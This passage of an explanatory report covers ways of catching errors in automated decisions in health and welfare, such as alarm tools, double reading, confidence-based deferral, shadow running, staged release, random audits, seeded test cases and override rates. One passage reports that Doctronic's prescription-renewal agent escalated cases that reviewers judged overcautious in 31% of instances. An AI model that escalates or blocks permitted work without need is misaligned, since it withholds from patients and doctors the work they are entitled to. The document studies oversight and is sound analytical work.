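The warnings had little effect until managers followed up on them. In the first weeks, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved. In the group without the tool, the software recorded warnings but hid them from clinicians. Penda then coached clinicians and sent each of them their rate of unresolved warnings, compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Sending clinicians these comparisons is a milder version of setting a target for agreement and carries some of the same risk, because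 a clinician can sometimes clear a warning by adding a sentence to the notes. But the share of visits that triggered a red warning also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians may have learned from the tool.

The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of the visits that ended in green and a treatment error in 33.6%, compared with 46.2% and 68.1% of the visits that ended in red. Errors were less common in the green visits, but a clinician who becomes less careful after seeing a green tick will still miss many errors. Reversing the roles therefore changes where the risk of omission arises but does not remove it.

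*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a trial of whether the tool helps patients get better, run at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients, to work with or without the tool. An expert panel judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days.

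Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. These raw rates are hard to compare because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, within a range from 13 fewer to one more.

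The tool again improved the records. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Antibiotic prescribing for fever did not change, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

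Better decisions may not have produced a detectable improvement in patients' health because most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) says that a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. The benefit may also be concentrated in a few visits. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer a child who may need surgery and whose condition she would otherwise have missed. A single case can't establish how often this happens.

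The trial also shows that the alarms lost much of their value because clinicians often did not fully follow sound warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. The usual danger in this arrangement is that people ignore good advice, whereas clinicians in the automation bias experiments mostly followed bad advice. The trial offered no special incentives to use the tool, unlike the active phase of the earlier study.

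An alarm system removes an error only if it flags the error and the clinician then corrects it. If it flags half of her errors and she corrects half of those, it removes a quarter of them. But a false alarm does harm only if she acts on it, and she still does the work herself, which should protect her skills better than reviewing finished outputs would.

### A second human reader

Adding another person seems the obvious way to catch more errors. How much it adds depends on whether the two people miss the same ones. Suppose each reader catches 50% of a system's wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, the second reader catches half of what the first one missed:

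1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%

If they miss the same cases, the pair catches only 50%, at twice the cost. Real pairs fall in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 37.5% of the errors would get past both, so the pair would catch 62.5%.

Several common practices make two readers more likely to miss the same errors. A second reader who sees the first reader's decision tends to be influenced by it. Giving both readers the same AI marks or the same faulty case note has a similar effect. To keep the readers independent, an agency has to hide the first decision from the second reader, and preferably give at least one of them evidence that did not come through the system.

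The rule for combining two opinions matters just as much. Take a system that gets 5% of cases wrong, and readers who each catch half of the errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs, all independently. The residual error rate then depends on who may change an output:

| Who can change the output | Catch rate | Wrongful change rate | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
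| One reader | 50% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Either of two readers | 75% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Two readers, only if they agree | 25% | 0.04% | 3.8% |
| Two readers, with a third if they disagree | 50% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

If either reader can change the output, the second adds so many wrongful changes that the agency gains nothing from its 2,000 reviews. Calling in a third reader for disagreements is by far the best arrangement in this example, and it adds little work because the first two disagree in only about 62 of 1,000 cases. European breast screening programmes commonly use a similar system, in which two radiologists read each scan and any disagreement goes to discussion or a third reader.

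The third reader also needs to be independent. If a junior worker defers to a senior one in a meeting, the case has in effect had only one reader. Bokov and colleagues cite a warning from observational research on hospital teams that a group decision is not guaranteed to be correct. Supervisors in Allegheny County already approve the screeners' recommendations, but because they can see those recommendations, their approval adds less than a separate judgement would.

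### Sending the uncertain cases to a person

Most agencies cannot afford to have two people read every case. With deferral, the system decides the cases where it has high confidence and passes the rest to a practitioner. Risk-based routing is less strict, because people give every case some attention and the risky ones more.

To set the threshold for deferral, the agency runs the system on past cases with known answers, sorts the outputs by the system's confidence and counts the errors above each possible cut-off. Invented results for 1,000 cases might look like this:

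| Confidence required | Cases the system decides | Errors among them | Cases left for a person | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 1 (0.3%) | 700 | 59 (8.4%) |
| 95% | 600 | 6 (1.0%) | 400 | 54 (13.5%) |
| 80% | 850 | 26 (3.1%) | 150 | 34 (22.7%) |

An agency that can accept a 1% error rate in the cases nobody checks would choose 95%. Its practitioner then has 400 cases to review instead of 1,000, so she can spend two and a half times as long on each. She also finds an error in about one case in seven instead of one in 17, which should help her catch them, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common.

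Six errors in 600 cases is a rate of 1%, but it is compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.2%. The agency also has to decide how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary scan before it can choose a threshold.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on routing comes from Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for the riskier examinations, the software's marks on suspicious areas.

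The results on detection and workload are from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The results on interval cancers, discovered between two rounds of screening, are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

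| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test because they include those the readers missed. There were 12% fewer with AI. This difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did.

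MASAI did not test deferral in the strict sense, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram. It also cannot separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the screen. In the British eye-tracking study, readers found fewer of the cancers that their software had failed to mark. The Swedish readers may have missed some cancers in this way too, but they found more overall. The trial is therefore a useful corrective to experiments that look only at the machine's errors. However, it covered only one country and one product, and its radiologists were already good at reading mammograms.

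### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The case for removing the practitioner altogether is strongest where the system can pick out plainly normal results. In 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification for software that reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist radiologists re-read the images to establish the right answers.

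The software was set to clear an X-ray only with very high confidence. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1%, while the hospitals' original reports had noted an abnormality in only 72%. Some of the rest were probably old or harmless changes that the radiologist did not think worth mentioning. For critical findings, the software missed one of 617 and the original reports missed 39 of 597. On these figures, an ordinary human reading would have added little for a patient whose X-ray the software cleared.

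The software cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, about 8% of the whole workload. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, about one in 13 of all the images it cleared, though only one of the ten had a critical finding. An agency adopting such a system needs to consider the one-in-13 figure as well as the 99.1%.

In a second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner and colleagues tested another product at several thresholds. When it had to flag at least 99.9% of abnormal images, it could clear 24.5% of the normal ones. Lowering the requirement to 98% raised that share to 52.7%. They also set it to miss as many abnormal images as the hospitals' own reports did. Its misses then included 27 critical findings, compared with 14 for the radiologists. Because the same error rate can lead to very different amounts of harm, the threshold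 has to account for how serious the missed findings are.

Both studies used X-rays that radiologists had already reported, so no patient's care depended on the software. According to epocrates, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon give better care than physicians with AI in five kinds of cognitive work. The X-ray studies support a much narrower claim than this forecast, about images in which a panel can agree on what is normal.

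### Why confident errors escape deferral

Deferral catches errors only if the system is unsure when it is wrong. Its confidence comes from the same data and model as its answer, so a fault in either can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. If Allegheny County had used deferral while its tool was missing families' histories, a model could have classed a family with a long record as low risk with high confidence and closed the case. No worker would then have looked up the file and found the missing history.

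A fixed rule has no confidence score. Robodebt's averaging and Arkansas's home-care software both produced exact figures with no indication of how reliable they were. An agency can add some crude checks, for example by having a person review any case where the result has changed sharply but the client's condition hasn't. Such a check would have flagged the cut in Tammy Dobbs's hours.

A threshold is also reliable only for cases like those used to set it. If a clinic starts to see patients from a group that was rare in the test data, the system may be just as confident but much less accurate. Reviewing the deferred cases will not reveal this, because the new errors are among the confident cases, which no person reads. The agency therefore has to send practitioners a random sample of the confident cases as well, which belongs with the checks made after decisions.

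### How strong the evidence is

The table rates each arrangement by how directly researchers have tested it. The last column is short because no known trial has tested any of these arrangements in social work, although some agencies use them informally.

| Arrangement | Effect on errors | Effect on time | Strength of evidence | Tested in social work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the output | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted in a laboratory task; no benefit in psychiatric risk judgements; no clear gain for physicians | About a minute longer per case, possibly chance | Moderate, from written cases only | No; Colorado teams did it by habit |
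| Showing uncertainty or reasons | Helps if checking is quick; can otherwise increase agreement with wrong answers | Little measured | Mixed | No |
| System raises alarms | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors in records (Korom and colleagues); effect on patients unclear (Agweyu and colleagues) | None | Strong for records, inconclusive for patients | No |
| Second human reader | Depends on independence and on who settles disagreements | About twice the reading | Established in breast screening; little tested on AI decisions | No; Allegheny supervisors approve recommendations |
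| Risk-based routing | 29% more cancers found, with similar false alarms (MASAI) | 44% fewer readings | Strong, from one large trial | No |
| System clears normal cases alone | 99.1% of abnormal X-rays flagged (Plesner and colleagues) | About 8% fewer X-rays to read | Moderate, from past images | No |

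## Pre-launch tests, audits and monitoring

A second reader or an alarm checks one case at a time, and it removes an error only if somebody notices what is wrong with that case. An agency can also look for errors across many cases by testing the system before launch and checking samples of its decisions afterwards.

### Shadow running and Amsterdam's Smart Check

In shadow running, the system processes real cases, but its outputs aren't used to make decisions. Staff work as before without seeing the outputs, and the agency later compares them with the staff's decisions. If the system wrongly refuses someone help, its error doesn't affect whether that person gets it.

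Amsterdam ran a test of this kind on Smart Check, a machine-learning model for welfare applications. City staff picked out applications that seemed to contain mistakes and passed them to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Smart Check was meant to make this selection instead. According to an analysis by investigative journalists, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

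The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants like this:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
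| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants were labelled worth investigating. When these rates differ between two groups, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure. The city admitted that these labels were partly a matter of opinion. It chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

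To do so, it retrained the model, giving more weight to people with Western nationalities among applicants worth investigating and to people with non-Western nationalities among the others. The gap between the two nationality groups almost vanished in testing, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city then let the model screen every incoming application from June to August 2023. (According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the screening ran from April to July and an employee checked the model's results.) The bias was now reversed, with Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, but they were hardly more likely to find anything. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

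Part of the problem was that over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose a model flags 80% of faulty applications and 20% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 applications are faulty, it flags 400 faulty ones and 100 sound ones, so 80% of its flags are right. If 7% are faulty, it flags 56 faulty ones and 186 sound ones, so only 23% are right. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for why the bias reversed.

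In the 2023 pilot, the model replaced the old process instead of running in shadow alongside it, so the city couldn't compare the model with its staff on the same applications. If the city had hidden the scores for those three months and let staff screen as usual, it could have made that comparison without anyone being investigated because of the model.

openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, says that the pilot did well on its chosen metrics and that the project ended because of concerns in the city council, which a panel representing the people most affected shared. Both accounts could be true if the metrics were different ones. A pass mark fixed before the pilot would have left less room for disagreement. Another Dutch municipality stopped developing a model for re-examining benefit recipients because it couldn't rule out indirect bias, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's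 *reexamining benefit recipients*.

A shadow run can't show how often practitioners would follow wrong outputs, because they don't see the outputs. The agency has to measure that separately.

### The Epic sepsis model at a new hospital

A system that works in one place may fail in another, so a hospital also needs results from patients whose data were not used to build it. The best-known warning comes from a model that hundreds of hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, made the model.

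Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without, where 50% is no better than chance. The result was 63%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own documents. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

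Kamran and colleagues (2024) also found that, at the same hospital, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 53% of the time when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. Researchers validating a system therefore have to check what information it had at the time when a warning would have been useful.

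Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The 2021 results come from the earlier version. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital then runs a slightly different model, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

### Staged release in Utah

Even after a good shadow test, an agency can give the system authority a little at a time. Utah took this approach with Doctronic, the company whose AI agent renews prescriptions. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases:

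| Phase | Cases | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The move from phase 1 to phase 2 matters most, because from then on a patient may already be taking a drug when a doctor finds that its renewal was a mistake. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company has described a second phase in which it samples 10% of cases. That would mean about 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

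In every phase, some cases go to a doctor automatically. Triggers include conflicting answers, signs of a complication, and a prescription database record showing a newer dose than the one on the label the patient photographed. A patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can send back any renewal.

The state has since tightened the first phase. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medications now needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the state's approval, before it can advance. This fixes a weakness in the original test. The list had 192 entries, so 250 patients with one prescription each would have supplied an average of 1.3 cases per drug, and correct renewals for blood-pressure tablets are little evidence that renewals for blood thinners will be correct. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from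 the list.

In the first five months, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations to renew. Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of two doctors found 97% of them appropriate. But the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also give the second doctor a random sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

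The agent sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers called 31% of those escalations overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may be sensible, but the doctors checked the system as it was before any such change.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. Where the agent and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic itself rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. These findings come from phase 1, when a doctor authorised every renewal, so they can't show how safe the agent is on its own.

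The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. The 91% figure had lacked this comparison, but the reviewers worked for the company. The state has started an independent evaluation.

Doctronic's original agreement includes a benchmark for how often doctors agree with its system but sets no pass mark. In a later pilot with another company, Legion Health, doctors must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Doctronic's figures of 91% and 97% would both fall below these thresholds.

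A pass mark is less reliable when it is based on fewer cases. To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements with doctors in its first 250 requests. A system that agrees with doctors 97% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of passing by luck. The doctors checking the system may also feel some pressure to agree with it if their employer can't advance until they do.

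### Skin lesions discharged without a dermatologist

Some NHS hospitals in England already let software discharge patients with suspected skin cancer without a dermatologist reviewing the case. The software, DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients whom a GP has urgently referred, and discharges those whose lesions it classes as harmless. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new technologies, recommended using DERM for three years on condition that hospitals collect more evidence, including on black and brown skin.

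A specialist soon finds out whether the tool was right to flag a lesion. But if the tool discharges the patient, the hospital may hear nothing more, just as agencies hear little about people they refuse. Hospitals can check for missed cancers by having dermatologists look at a sample of discharged patients' lesions and by searching cancer records for discharged patients. The sample has to be large, because missed cancers should be rare.

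### How many decisions to audit

In a random audit, an independent expert re-decides a sample of cases that the agency has picked by chance. The sample size follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n decisions in the sample are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that has to equal 5%:

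(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate (p) | Decisions to audit (n) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, if a system makes one error in every N cases, reviewers need to check about 3N cases to be fairly sure of finding an error. If DERM missed one cancer in every 500 patients it discharged, a hospital would need to re-read the photographs of about 1,500 of those patients to be fairly sure of finding a missed cancer.

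By the same formula, the 250 cases in Utah's first phase would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong renewal if 1% of the agent's renewals were wrong. If one in 1,000 were dangerously wrong, the chance of including at least one of those would be only 22%. In phase 3, a company that handled 1,000 renewals a month and checked 5% of them would need six months to review 299.

These numbers assume that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises half of them, the audit needs about twice as many cases (598 at an error rate of 1%). She should also decide each case before she sees the system's output, or automation bias will affect the audit too.

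An audit that finds no errors in 299 cases suggests that the error rate is below 1%. Measuring an error rate takes more cases than detecting one. If the auditor finds three errors instead, the estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%.

A random sample is also an inefficient way to find a fault that affects a small group. When Arkansas's software miscoded cerebral palsy, it probably got the hours wrong for only a small share of clients. If the error had affected one client in 200, an auditor would have needed 598 random files for a 95% chance of including an affected client. An auditor who pulled one file for each diagnosis on the form could have found the fault in the cerebral palsy file. Agencies therefore need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and a deliberate one that covers every diagnosis, language and type of household.

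Auditing only the cases that clients appeal, or that software has flagged as doubtful, is cheaper and tends to find more errors per file, but it can't show the error rate across all decisions. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and 300 are wrong. Clients appeal 200 decisions, of which 120 are wrong. An audit of appeals would find an error rate of 60%, when the true rate is 3%, and would miss the other 180 errors. If the agency then made its appeal form harder to complete and only 50 people appealed, an audit would find fewer errors even though the system was no better.

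### Seeded cases

Audits measure the errors that remain after review. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, an agency can use seeded cases, which contain known errors and are mixed in with real cases. If a reviewer catches the errors in 30 of 50 seeded cases, her catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. If the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, she would then miss between about six and 11 of them. Halving that range takes roughly four times as many seeded cases.

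The agency should also include some correct outputs in the test, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything will score 100%. The planted errors need to resemble real ones. A reviewer can spot a dose 100 times too high without opening the patient's blood results, but she needs those results to spot a plausible dose that is wrong for the patient's kidneys. Past audits are a good source of realistic examples.

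Airports routinely use seeding. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and the screener learns afterwards whether she caught them. This method, called threat image projection, is partly meant to keep screeners alert when real weapons almost never appear.

There is some evidence that short practice sessions with frequent errors and immediate feedback can help reviewers catch rare errors. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) asked volunteers to search for weapons in images of baggage. Several attempts to stop them from missing rare weapons failed. Short bursts of frequent weapons with immediate feedback did help, and the benefit lasted after weapons became rare again and feedback stopped. The researchers attributed the misses to people being less ready to report a weapon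 when weapons are rare, with no change in their ability to tell weapons from other objects. A reviewer who responded to practice in the same way would catch more errors but also change more correct outputs.

The feedback seems to matter, because adding a few targets doesn't by itself make errors common. In the 2005 experiment with cluttered pictures, volunteers missed 30% of targets when 1% of pictures had one and 16% when 10% did. To raise the share of cases with errors from 1% to 10%, an agency would have to add 100 seeded cases to every 1,000 real ones. Evans and colleagues measured a catch rate by planting mammograms, but they deliberately kept cancer rare, so their study didn't test whether seeding keeps radiologists alert. Nobody appears to have tested this with social workers who review automated decisions.

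Agencies that seed test cases in live care also face limits that airports don't face to the same degree. An agency must never put a false entry in a real client's record, because other practitioners may copy it before anyone removes it. It can invent a client instead, but it has to stop the case before it triggers a home visit or takes up a scanner appointment. Seeded cases also take reviewers' time away from real people who are waiting. Staff should know that the agency seeds cases, but not which ones. Managers will learn more if they use the results to change workloads and screens before they use them to discipline anyone.

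### What override rates can and can't show

Most agencies already have a cheaper number, the share of outputs that reviewers override. In terms of the review formula:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

Very different situations can produce the same rate, as these two invented agencies show:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate (e) | 2% | 15% |
| Catch rate (c) | 90% | 10% |
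| Wrongful change rate (f) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Override rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Decisions still wrong after review | 0.4% | 14.0% |

A manager who knows only that staff override 2% of a system's outputs can't tell whether the system is good and the reviewers are careful, or the system is poor and the reviewers approve almost everything.

Seeded cases can separate the two. Once the agency has estimates of c and f, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the system's error rate:

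e = (override rate − f) / (c − f)

If reviewers override 4% of outputs, catch 60% of planted errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, the system's error rate is about 5%. This estimate is sensitive to the rate of wrong changes. If that rate is really 2%, the estimate falls to 3.4%, and it takes several hundred planted cases with correct outputs to tell 1% from 2%. A random audit is a useful check on the estimate.

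Override rates are more useful as a warning when they change over time or differ between reviewers. A jump the week after a software update suggests that the update broke something. If one reviewer overrides 8% of outputs and a colleague with similar cases overrides none, either could be wrong, and someone should read a sample of both reviewers' files. A slow decline may mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking. Where reviewers can't override outputs, as in Australia's home-care assessments, the agency can still record how often they disagree with them.

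Complaints and appeals reach the agency late and come from a minority of clients, so their number is a poor measure of accuracy. Their content is more useful, because a client may describe a fault that auditors had not thought to check for. Three complaints from people with the same diagnosis justify a search of every similar case, even if complaints overall are falling.

### Who can stop the system

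A warning does little good unless someone who receives it can act on it. In Utah, several bodies had views on the Doctronic pilot, but only two parties could end it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for an immediate suspension. The American College of Physicians also wrote to the board, opposing autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. The Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) replied that a doctor still reviewed every refill. It declined to suspend the pilot, finding that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

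Under the agreement, the office or the company can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The office approved the pilot and wants to learn from it, so the office has some interest in letting the pilot continue. That doesn't make its decision wrong, since doctors were still checking everything. But this justification is weaker in phase 2, when the licensing board will still have no power to stop the system. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

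Utah's newer pilots rely less on anyone's discretion. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced in October, one of which lets software prescribe certain acne drugs. Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's rules for pilots that diagnose and treat, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report automatically triggers an immediate pause, and doctors go back to reviewing every case.

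Someone also has to be able to do the work while the system is off. If software renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and a doctor needs three minutes for each, a pause creates 500 hours of work a month, enough for three or four full-time doctors. An agency that has let those doctors go will find it very hard to pause the system, because patients would run out of medication.

### Finding and reopening past cases

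Stopping the system protects future clients, but earlier wrong decisions stay in force. To reopen them, the agency needs a record of every decision that includes the facts the system used, the software version, the output, any override and the names of everyone who received the result. Doctronic's agreement requires it to log every decision point. Without such records, staff have to reconstruct each file by hand, as in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

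Suppose a home-care agency discovers in September that a March update removed diabetes from the calculation of clients' care hours. The agency can list every client with diabetes whose hours the system has set since March, run the corrected rule on their stored answers and see whose hours change. It can then restore those hours, reimburse clients for care they bought themselves and send corrections to the hospitals and care providers that received the old results. The agency should do this without requiring clients to appeal, because most of them won't.

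Rerunning cases through the corrected software fixes wrong decisions when the error was in the rule and the recorded facts were accurate. If a false sentence in a case note caused the decision, the software will produce the same wrong result, so a person has to check the note against the recording or with the client. The agency can start with the files of people who lost care completely or whose health is getting worse.

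Some clients will turn out to have been overpaid. If the agency reclaims the money, people who reported their circumstances correctly have to pay for its mistake, and some may already have spent the money on care. It is better to decide before launch whether to reclaim overpayments, because staff who expect a fault to lead to many repayment demands have a reason not to report it.
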